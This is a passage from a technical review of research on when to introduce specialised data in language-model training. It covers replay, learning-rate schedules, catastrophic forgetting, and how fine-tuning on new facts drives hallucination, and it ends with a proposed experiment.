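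In one test, 135-million-parameter models were pre-trained on web text mixed with varying amounts of a music dataset, from none to all of it. They were then trained on the music until they stopped improving, at which point they performed about equally well on it. After training on a further 200 million tokens of chemistry, the models pre-trained with music had kept much more of their ability on music. A team that tests a model only at the end of its own training would miss this advantage.

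Those models had also trained on more music in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a stricter version in which every model trained on the music exactly once, partly in pre-training and partly afterwards. Moving more of the music into pre-training made a model worse at music immediately after the second stage but better at it after the later fine-tuning on chemistry. The best split depends on which of these the developer cares about, and Feng and colleagues read the result as favouring an intermediate split for a developer who cares about both. The pattern was the same when instruction data was the target source and the later fine-tuning used either music or chemistry. *Mix Early, Forget Less*, from the ICLR conference, also reports that a few per cent of relevant data in pre-training makes a model more resistant to forgetting, but its design is so similar that the two studies should probably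 count as one piece of evidence.

Feng and colleagues also found that replay and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, each added to the benefit of early mixing. In the specialised pre-training experiments, replaying 10 per cent general text during fine-tuning also helped the ordinary model, but that model still performed much worse than the one trained earlier on the specialised source.

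### General text mixed into the later stages

A team that starts from a finished base model can no longer place anything early. It can still decide how much general text to replay alongside its specialised text. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) describes the effect with a short formula. If a fraction *p* of the tokens comes from general text, then

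loss on the mixture = (1 − *p*) × loss on the specialised text + *p* × loss on the general text

Replay therefore penalises any change that makes the model worse at general text. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that it can also improve performance on the specialised task, although developers usually assume that replay makes the model worse at that task.

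The models had 150 million parameters and were trained for 4 billion tokens in total, with only 4 million tokens of specialised text. Each gain is reported as data efficiency, which is how many times as much specialised text the ordinary method would need to reach the same loss. In the fine-tuning set-up, the learning rate restarts for the specialised stage, as it does for a team working on a downloaded model. In the midtraining set-up, one schedule covers the whole run and the learning rate falls only over the last 10 per cent.

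| Specialised source | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay in midtraining | Midtraining, with replay and some specialised text early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction data | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| Mathematics | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Code | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

The first column is relative to ordinary fine-tuning, and the other two are relative to midtraining with all the specialised text at the end and no replay. A figure caption in the paper lists 1.87 and 2.06 under mathematics, but the detailed results list them under instruction data. Replay helped most when the model had seen none of the specialised source before. When three-quarters of the source was already in pre-training, replay no longer helped and sometimes hurt. Kotha and Liang tentatively suggest that replay steadies the first few updates after the switch and stops the model from fitting the noise in a very small sample.

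The learning rate mattered far more than replay. Moving from the fine-tuning set-up to the midtraining one, without replay, raised data efficiency by a factor of 2.8 for instruction data, 6.4 for mathematics and 9.9 for code. For mathematics, lowering the learning rate only over the final tenth of the run, instead of throughout, had the same effect as using 28 times as much data.

In October 2026, *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* reported a larger set of experiments showing that the learning rate can determine whether replay helps. The experiments started with a 630-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and continued its training on 21 billion more tokens, a fixed number of which were mathematics. The mathematics either came in one pure block at the end or started earlier and shared its batches with web text. The early mixture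 gave a lower loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout this extra training, but the pure block gave a lower loss when the learning rate was constant. This reversal appeared with all three amounts of mathematics and in a 3-billion-parameter model of a different design.

The likely reason is that, with a fixed amount of specialised text, spreading the mathematics over more batches means starting sooner, when a falling learning rate is still high enough for the model to learn quickly. If the rate never falls, starting early has no such advantage, and later batches partly undo what the model learned. This fits the training re-evaluation curve, on which the learning rate largely determines which batches a model retains. It also suggests that some of the timing effect in the midtraining study came from its learning-rate schedule.

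Across 19 series of runs, the best results came from holding the learning rate at its peak and lowering it only over the last 10 to 40 per cent of the period that contained mathematics. A team that copies a learning-rate schedule from a general model, in which the rate starts falling before the specialised text is introduced, wastes some of that text. Loss on web text was lower with replay under either schedule, so a team that also wants a good general model has a reason to use replay whichever schedule it chooses.

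Replay has worked on larger models too. Kotha and Liang fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on recorded examples of people navigating websites, and mixing in general instruction data raised its accuracy by up to 4.5 per cent from a starting point of 32.9. They also trained the base version of the model on 200 million tokens of Basque, and replay raised its score on Basque reasoning questions by up to 2 per cent. Neither model's original training data was public, so they replayed openly available text of a similar kind. Replay also requires more compute, because the stage takes twice as long if half the steps go to general text.

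### A fusion model that stopped answering

How much a model forgets in continued pre-training varies a lot between projects. Li, Zhang and colleagues, who devised the loss-multiplier rule, conclude from earlier studies that severe forgetting happens only in some circumstances. A recent case also raises the question of what a model has lost when its scores drop.

*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026) describes Prospero, a model for fusion research from Los Alamos National Laboratory and NVIDIA. Its developers took an open 49-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions and trained it on 1.3 million scientific documents, about 17 billion tokens. As an intermediate version was trained on more fusion text, its score fell on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, mostly because it left questions unanswered. Fine-tuning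 on a broader set of data restored the accuracy and eliminated the unanswered questions.

This looks more like damaged question-answering behaviour than lost knowledge, which matches the earlier evidence that document training weakens instruction-following. Forgotten physics would be much harder to restore with fine-tuning, although some relearning may have occurred, since 83 per cent of the question-and-answer pairs in the fine-tuning set covered mathematics and general science. The finished model scored nearly 16 per cent higher than its starting point on GPQA and 10.7 points higher on 250 fusion questions written by experts.

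Radha and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the 17 billion tokens of documents contributed anything, because they did not train a model with fine-tuning alone. They recommend that a team first test what existing models know and whether retrieval, which fetches documents relevant to each question, closes the gap. Retrieval raised the score of another small model, Gemma 4, from 34.7 to 48.5 on the same questions, a larger gain than Prospero's. Claude Sonnet 5, a general model, scored 69.2 without any documents, while Prospero scored roughly 40.

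### Model size, distance from web text and access to pre-training

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models need early specialised text less. Harwani and Zheng's results with image classifiers suggest that they do. Yet the gain from midtraining on code was larger at 1 billion parameters than at 70 million, and the gain from specialised pre-training grew as model size increased from 300 million to 3 billion parameters. These results probably reflect different problems. Spare capacity helps a network learn a second task after a misleading first one, but it also makes memorising a small dataset easier, and early mixing seems to help mainly by limiting memorisation. Memorisation is the more relevant problem for a hospital or law firm with a small private collection. None of the early-mixing experiments goes beyond 3 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in the much larger models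 that most teams adapt.

Distance from web text is the better guide to how much introducing specialised text early helps, with one exception. Midtraining helped most with code and mathematics, and specialised pre-training helped music and proofs more than chemistry. In an English-to-Japanese translation test by the same company researchers, including the translation data early lowered the loss by about 2 per cent when a tenth of the general text was Japanese and by about 5 per cent when almost none was. The exception is Kotha and Liang's study, in which code was the furthest source from the web text, but including some of it early gave no improvement over replay. Instruction data, the nearest source, gained most. The study used only 4 million specialised tokens, compared with hundreds of millions or billions in the others, and with so little text the details of repetition may matter more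 than distance.

Health is already a common subject on the web, so ordinary medical prose is fairly close to web text, and the 0.8 per cent gain for chemistry is probably a better guide to medicine than the 2 per cent gain for music. Clinical notes full of abbreviations, or coded drug records, may behave more like code. Developers whose medical data includes both kinds of text might introduce only the notes and records early.

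All of this depends on access to pre-training, which Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, had in full when it built a medical model from scratch. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) describes training on 20 trillion tokens in three stages, each with a higher proportion of medical text and more complex material than the last. Medical experts supplied over a trillion tokens from more than 200 sources, and the company used small trial models to help set the mixture. The plan amounts to two successive midtraining phases, and few organisations could afford it.

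Training a 1-billion-parameter model with the specialised text included costs more than fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter one, but the smaller model is cheaper to run. The company behind specialised pre-training estimates that the smaller model breaks even after about a trillion tokens of use, or a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. A national health service might reach that volume, but a single hospital almost certainly would not.

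Developers who start from a model that somebody else has trained make their main decision about early placement when they choose that model. Borodin and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on between 20 billion and 4 trillion tokens of general text, then gave them all the same continued pre-training on mathematics. The models trained on more general text ended up better at mathematics, although all of them had been similarly poor at it before the continued pre-training. Liu and colleagues cite other research in which very long pre-training made models forget more during fine-tuning, so the benefit of more general text may depend on the training that follows.

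The checkpoint a team starts from also matters. Most developers release a model after its learning rate has fallen almost to zero, so fine-tuning has to raise the rate again. Kotha and Liang think that much of the advantage of their midtraining set-up comes from avoiding this restart. They ask developers to publish the checkpoint from just before the rate begins to fall, along with the optimiser's stored averages of recent gradients. A team could then add its specialised text while the rate was still high and lower the rate afterwards.

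## Data order and hallucination

The experiments on when to introduce specialised text mostly measured loss, and those on documents and questions counted correct answers. Neither measure tells a team how often a model states something false when it could have said that it did not know. Yet developers give hallucination as a reason for preferring one order to another, and they can mean three different things by it:

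- A model that practises answering questions before it has learned the material learns to guess.
- A model that learns new facts late in training starts to give false answers, even to questions it used to get right.
- A model that reads specialised text before general text hallucinates more than a model that reads the general text first.

Each claim needs its own experiment. Guessing appears in answers to questions about things the model never learned, while damage from new facts appears in answers to questions it could answer before. To test the claim about specialised text, researchers would have to swap the order of two sets of documents and change nothing else.

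### Practising answers before learning the material

The textbook analogy behind HuatuoGPT-II is a version of the claim about guessing. Chen and colleagues write that the wrong order "could lead to random guesses", but the evidence for their schedule does not test this. It comes from multiple-choice exams, where a lucky guess scores the same as knowledge, and from comparisons in which physicians or GPT-4 chose the better of two answers. GPT-4 was told to look for accurate descriptions and for prescriptions that consider contraindications and dosages, so a dangerous error should have made a model lose the comparison, but a model could also win with a fuller or clearer answer. None of the runs put the patient questions first, so there was no model trained in that order whose guesses they could have counted.

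The mechanism is still plausible. Suppose the fine-tuning data contains the question "When was John Estes born?" with the answer 1987, and John Estes appears nowhere in the model's earlier training data. The model cannot infer the year, but it can lower its loss by learning that the answer is a year. If it spreads its probability evenly over 80 plausible years, the loss on the answer is about 4.4. If it gives half its probability to "I don't know" and spreads the rest over the years, the loss rises to about 5.1. Training therefore pushes the model towards naming a plausible year for anyone.

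Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, take the John Estes example from this line of argument and propose a way to remove the incentive. Their method, Prereq-Tune, teaches the facts first and the answering skill second, using two adapters on top of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

1. A language model breaks the answers in the fine-tuning data into single facts and rewrites each one several times.
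2. The developers train a knowledge adapter on these statements.
3. They freeze the knowledge adapter and train a second one, the skill adapter, on the fine-tuning questions. The model now knows the answers, so the skill adapter does not have to learn to make them up.
4. They throw the knowledge adapter away and keep the original model with the skill adapter.

The facts disappear in the last step, so they do not have to be true. Liu and colleagues invented people and trained several knowledge adapters with different facts about each of them. One adapter might hold only the birth year of the fictitious Avery Linwood, and another only her birthplace. The correct response to the same request for a biography therefore differs between adapters, and the skill adapter can lower its loss only by using the facts in the current knowledge adapter.

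A program scored biographies and summaries of medical topics by splitting each text into single claims and checking them against Wikipedia. The last column gives accuracy on PopQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Fine-tuning | Biographies, claims correct | Medical summaries, claims correct | Short questions, answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on real examples | 32.7% | 69.9% | 46.4% |
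| Only on examples the model already knew about | 41.2% | 65.9% | 45.3% |
| Same data as Prereq-Tune, without the knowledge stage | 15.4% | 64.4% | 45.0% |
| Prereq-Tune | 45.3% | 74.4% | 47.9% |

Training on invented people gave the best result in the table when combined with the knowledge stage, but without that stage it cut the accuracy of biographies to less than half that of ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the gain in biographies may come from making fewer claims, since accuracy tends to fall as models make more claims, and Prereq-Tune made 16.0 per biography against 20.8 for ordinary fine-tuning. Prereq-Tune still led when Liu and colleagues compared models that made similar numbers of claims. The medical summaries were equally long under both methods, so length does not explain the 4.4-point gain there. Even the best model got more than half of its biographical claims wrong, and about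 a quarter of its medical ones.

A further check shows that the skill adapter works as its designers intended. They gave the model one of two knowledge adapters with conflicting facts about the same invented people, none of whom had appeared in the skill training. The model's answers matched the adapter it was given about 95 per cent of the time. With neither adapter, it did no better than a model that had never trained on invented people.

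This is good evidence that a model should know the answers to the questions it practises on. It is weaker evidence about the order of documents and instruction data, because the knowledge stage adds training that the comparison model did not get, the model then loses that knowledge, and no run learned the facts after the questions. The pre-instruction-tuning experiments did vary that order, and the model answered more questions about new articles correctly when each practice question came before its own article. Those models had no training in declining to answer, so more right answers meant fewer false ones. However, Jiang and colleagues did not ask about things the models had never read, where a habit of guessing would do the most harm.

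The argument about guessing also applies to HuatuoGPT-II. Rewriting turned 5.25 million medical fragments into questions, and Baichuan2 presumably could not have answered many of them. The model was therefore trained on unfamiliar answers from the first batch, regardless of which data came last. If the argument is right, this should have encouraged some hallucination even as exam scores improved, and the exams could not have detected it.

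Liu and colleagues also trained the model to decline questions it cannot answer. The model cannot know an invented fact that they leave out of the knowledge adapter, so "I don't know" is the correct answer to a question about it. With real facts, a developer can never be sure what the base model has already learned from the web. The improvement over a method that uses real data was small. On questions the model could answer, correct answers rose from 53.2 to 54.9 per cent, and needless refusals fell from 35.5 to 33.6 per cent. Under both methods, it declined about 85 per cent of the questions it could not answer. Refusing a third of the questions it could answer would be a serious drawback in a medical assistant, though perhaps a lesser one than inventing a dose.

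### Confident answers about strangers

A model can learn to give confident false answers without being trained on questions. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models of 44 million parameters only on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. They tested the models on each person's facts in wordings the models had not seen for that person, which rules out reciting memorised text, and measured the loss on the words that state an attribute.

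For a person who never appeared in training, the best possible prediction is the overall distribution. If there were 200 equally common universities, a model that gave each a probability of 0.5 per cent would have a loss of 5.3. A model that put 90 per cent on a single university would nearly always be wrong, and its average loss would be about 7.6. A loss above 5.3 is therefore a sign of unjustified confidence.

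The models began to hallucinate as soon as they started to learn facts about the people in their training data, confidently predicting false attributes for people who were not in it. They were somewhat less confident about these people than about those in the training data, so a developer might be able to use a model's probabilities to decide when it should decline to answer. The textbook analogy doesn't fit this result well, because the models were trained only on documents and still hallucinated, so putting documents first cannot be enough to prevent hallucination.

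Zucchet and colleagues then trained the finished models on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, performance on the original people collapsed, while the model had learned almost nothing about the new ones. The collapse was worse with more new people. The model did learn about them if training continued long enough. Further training on some of the original people did no comparable damage, so the new facts caused the collapse, not the extra training.

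Replay, which mixed the original biographies back in, let the model recover much of what it had lost, but performance still dropped at the start. A short fine-tuning run could therefore stop while performance is near its lowest.

One of their results favours training on a small group of people first and on everybody afterwards. The models first learned only general statistics, then went through a plateau before they learned anything about individuals. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During it, the models developed the attention patterns (the way a model links each word to earlier ones) that let them look up a fact by name. Models that started with a small group got through the plateau sooner and had learned more by the end, with the largest gains when the data covered many people. A medical team might try starting with a few hundred well-documented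 drugs, though the result comes from invented biographies and the training mix contained nothing else.

### What new facts do to old ones

Zucchet and colleagues used tiny models trained only on biographies. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues found similar damage in models with ordinary pre-training, mainly in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters (*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, April 2026). They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model got right before fine-tuning.

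The researchers first tested which facts the model could already recall. They gave it a large set of short questions, such as the capital of a country, and asked each one 20 times with different worked examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as known if the model was consistently right and as new if it was never right, and dropped the rest. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 new facts and tested it on known facts held out of training.

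| What the model trained on, and which parameters could change | New facts learned | Known facts outside training, still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Known and new facts, all parameters | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known facts only, all parameters | none in training | 95.8% |
| Known and new facts, feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Known and new facts, attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

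In the first epoch or two, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the facts outside training rose to 93 per cent. This accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model began to absorb the new facts. Accuracy stayed stable in a model trained only on known facts, so fine-tuning is not harmful in itself. Larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, followed the same pattern.

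Freezing most of the model is one remedy. Feed-forward layers process each word's position separately, and earlier research suggests that they store much of a model's factual knowledge. When Kaplan and colleagues let only the attention layers change, the model learned the format and kept its old facts but learned almost none of the new ones. That would suit a team that wants to change how a model replies without adding knowledge. For teams that need the new facts, they propose self-distillation:

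1. Train the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the format.
2. Save a frozen copy.
3. Continue training on known and new facts together, with an extra term in the loss:

loss = next-word loss + *λ* × (difference between the copy's predicted probabilities and the model's)

The extra self-distillation term, used with *λ* = 1, penalises the model for drifting from its earlier predictions. With it, accuracy on old facts fell about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts, within 1.5 points. The protection probably does not come from the order of the schedule, which puts known facts before new ones. When the penalty instead applied to changes in the parameters themselves, measured from a saved snapshot, final accuracy on old facts was 78 to 84 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for self-distillation.

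Half of the facts in this experiment were new, a far larger share than in most instruction data. With 15,000 ordinary instruction items from the Alpaca dataset, accuracy on old facts fell by 7.4 points from the highest level that any run reached, but ended only 2.6 points below the model's starting level. With self-distillation, accuracy ended about 3 points above the starting level, and the model's answers to instructions were as good as those from normal fine-tuning. A typical team is likely to see losses closer to the Alpaca losses than to the 15 points.

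New facts do more damage to a model's existing knowledge when they involve names similar to ones it already knows. Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names pieced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After the model learned a million facts about places with name-like labels, its score on old facts fell by 39 points. It fell by at most 4 when the places had codes, although the model learned all the new facts in both cases. With 10,000 facts, the drop grew with the similarity between the new names and real cities in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning, from 2.1 points for codes to 10.3 for the most realistic names.

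This counts against a habit of guessing as the cause of the lost facts, because both kinds of place gave the model equal practice at answering questions it could not know. They explain it instead with a simple picture of memory. A model stores each fact as a link between the internal representation of a subject and its answer. When it learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the update also pushes the answer for similar subjects, such as Milan, towards Greece. From this they derive a formula in which a stored fact becomes more likely to be forgotten as the following ratio gets smaller:

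*m* ÷ (*η* × √(*S* ÷ *d*))

Here *m* is how far the correct answer's score is above the next-highest score, *η* is the learning rate, and *d* is the length of the vectors that represent subjects. *S* is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared similarity to the stored subject. A fact the model knows well is therefore safer, and a lower learning rate helps.

The formula can rank conditions but cannot predict the size of the loss. The codes had an average similarity to real cities of 0.45, so a million of them would give an *S* of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like facts can give at most 10,000. Taken literally, the formula predicts that the codes do more damage, but they did much less. Kaplan and colleagues call their account qualitative.

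Medicine may be one of the harder fields in which to train a model on new facts without causing errors about old ones. Drugs of the same class often have similar names by design, so training on facts about a new drug may make the model less accurate about the established ones. A team can check for this by testing its model on the older drugs in the class before and after training.

### Known facts at the end of fine-tuning

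Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, varied when a model learned facts as well as whether those facts were known or new. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. A 1.5-billion-parameter model read biographies of 2,000 of them in continued pre-training. Half of these people supplied known facts for fine-tuning and the other half supplied the test questions. The remaining 1,000 people were new to the model.

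The model was first fine-tuned on questions about all four attributes, and then every fact about one attribute was made new. When birth years were new, accuracy on birth years fell from 54.9 to 25.2 per cent. Accuracy on the other attributes changed little (for death years, it fell from 65.0 to 61.8), and accuracy on real-world questions fell from 19.9 to 17.9. A few new facts did limited harm when mixed with many known facts of the same kind, but much more when they were the only examples of their kind. A dataset with a low overall share of new facts can therefore still be risky if they all concern one topic.

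Dang and colleagues' remedy, KnownPatch, changes only the order of the fine-tuning data. The model trains first on new facts of every kind, then on a final "patch" of known facts that makes up 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the data. They compared this with training on the same items in shuffled order. With a 20 per cent patch, the model came close to one trained entirely on known facts, and on real-world questions it was slightly better. Even a 5 per cent patch did substantially better than shuffling. The patch also helped with attributes it did not contain, so the improvement did not come simply from repeating the facts in it.

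This is the clearest evidence in the field that order affects false answers, because both runs used the same data. The comparison covers a deliberately bad case, in which at least 80 per cent of the fine-tuning data was new. A team that wants its model to keep the new facts should also check that the model still knows them after the patch. Models trained for the standard three epochs may not have learned all of them in the first place, since Dang and colleagues needed 20 epochs to teach the model most of the training facts.

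Dang and colleagues explain the harm differently from the other groups. In their models, training on new facts lowered the attention to the name in a question, and known facts at the end restored it. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns hardly changed in their biography models, and they reproduced the forgetting in a small network without attention. The two groups did not measure quite the same thing, since Dang and colleagues looked at attention to names in the middle layers of a pretrained model. The freezing experiment by Kaplan and colleagues also points to the feed-forward layers, though freezing shows where the model stores new facts and not necessarily how it loses old ones.

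The studies agree more on where the harm spreads. Dang and colleagues trained a model on new facts in one reasoning task, and its accuracy on that task fell by 25.6 points. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points on a task with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7 points on one with the same meaning but different wording. As with the name-like places, surface resemblance seems to matter most.

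Continued pre-training can cause the same damage. Dang and colleagues joined questions and answers about new people into plain text and trained the model on it as documents. With their original settings, accuracy on birth years fell only from 65.5 to 56.0 per cent when the birth years were new. With ten times as much data, a model trained on known facts scored 81.7 per cent and a model trained on new birth years scored 13.0. They attribute the larger gap to the number of updates. Textbook prose might behave differently, because this text was made up of questions and answers, but a separate document stage does not guarantee safety.

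This makes the content of the last batches important for a schedule such as priority sampling. HuatuoGPT-II's training ends with patient questions answered by GPT-4, a much stronger model, and some of those answers probably contain facts that a 7-billion-parameter model has not learned even after training on the documents. Before the final stage, a developer could ask the partly trained model each question several times and save for the end the questions it answers consistently well. Long medical answers are harder to check than birth years, because a reply can give the right diagnosis but the wrong dose.

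### Specialised text before general text

The claim about specialised text has the least support of the three. Harwani and Zheng's specialised-first experiments measured only loss, and no study in this section compared how many false answers models give after training on general and specialised documents in different orders.

The closest evidence is a comparison of finished models. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (June 2026), Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues asked 18 models to write a 200-word paragraph on each of 2,500 topics, from engineering to philosophy, and then to give references supporting it. They mainly compared nine general models with seven scientific ones built on general models.

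One of their measures, VeriScore, uses a program to extract the claims from each paragraph and look for support in web search results. It rewards paragraphs for the share of their claims that have support and for containing enough of them. The median was 0.647 for the general models and 0.600 for the scientific ones. The gap is about an eighth of the typical spread of the scores, which is a small effect, and it comes from only three of the seven pairs, because the searches were expensive. These are the average scores:

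| General model | Scientific model built on it | General | Scientific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 70B | SciTulu 70B | 0.662 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenScholar 8B | 0.604 | 0.629 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SciLitLLM 7B | 0.594 | 0.549 |

One scientific model did worse than its base, one did better and one was about the same. Averaged over the three pairs, the scores are 0.62 and 0.61. The scientific models did worse on a second measure, which checks claims against a survey paper on the topic, by 5 to 7 points in four of the seven pairs. But that measure agreed with human judges barely more often than chance. VeriScore agreed with them on 69 per cent of claims, close to the 72 per cent on which the judges agreed with one another.

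The models differed most clearly in their references. Every scientific model scored lower than its base on a measure of how many of the cited references exist, although some of the drop reflects how few references the scientific models gave. SciTulu 70B listed about two per topic, compared with about five for its base model. The scientific models also used slightly more assertive language while assigning lower probabilities to their own words. Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest that these models picked up the confident style of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it.

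The comparison provides almost no evidence about order, because all the scientific models learned general text first. It can at most show that specialised training after general training sometimes makes a model less reliable, which would agree with the experiments on facts introduced late in training. Even that is uncertain, because the scientific models were trained differently. SciLitLLM was trained on textbooks and journals and then on millions of instruction items, while SciTulu was trained on instructions about scientific papers, with no separate document stage. Abu Ahmad and colleagues list the training method, the choice of texts and the mixture ratios among the factors they could not control.

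Training on specialised text first could plausibly cause hallucination indirectly. A model that reads its medical text first may forget much of it while reading the web. When the developers later fine-tune it on medical questions, many of the answers will be new to it again, and training on new answers is what causes hallucination at this stage. If this explanation is right, replaying some of the medical text shortly before fine-tuning should prevent these false answers.

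### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would need small models trained from scratch, because a downloaded base model has already read its general text. It could go as follows:

1. The researchers assemble one set of general text and one of medical text. They add articles about invented drugs to the medical text and about invented towns to the general text, with each fact in several wordings, so that they know exactly what the model could have learned and how often it came up.
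2. They train the same model on the same tokens in three orders, with the medical text first, last or shuffled throughout. Each order needs at least three runs from different starting points.
3. All the models get identical fine-tuning on questions about everyday facts that every one of them already knows, with some unanswerable questions to which the right reply is "I don't know".
4. The researchers ask about the invented drugs, the invented towns and a further group of drugs that appear nowhere in the data. They record each answer as correct, false or declined.

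Since the learning rate largely determines which text a model retains, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with a second learning-rate schedule. With 5,000 questions in each group, chance would typically move the difference between two models by about one percentage point, so an effect of three or four points would be detectable if the runs within each order agreed. Three orders, three starting points and two schedules make 18 runs. Groups that study early mixing have already trained models on 128 billion tokens or more, so 18 smaller runs should be feasible.

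Drugs that appear nowhere in the training data are the better test of whether data order affects hallucination, because no model can know them and the only correct reply is to decline. If models that read the medical text first invent facts about these drugs more often than the others do, the order has changed how readily a model makes things up. False answers about the invented drugs in the medical text are weaker evidence, because a model that read that text first may have forgotten those drugs and will then get more questions wrong even if it is no more inclined to make things up.

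The researchers could then repeat the fine-tuning with questions about the invented drugs. If the medical-first models are no worse than the others after fine-tuning on everyday facts but worse after fine-tuning on the drugs, the extra hallucination comes from training on facts the models had forgotten, which are new to them again. If they are no worse in either case, developers can drop hallucination as a reason to put general text first and choose the order by loss and accuracy alone.
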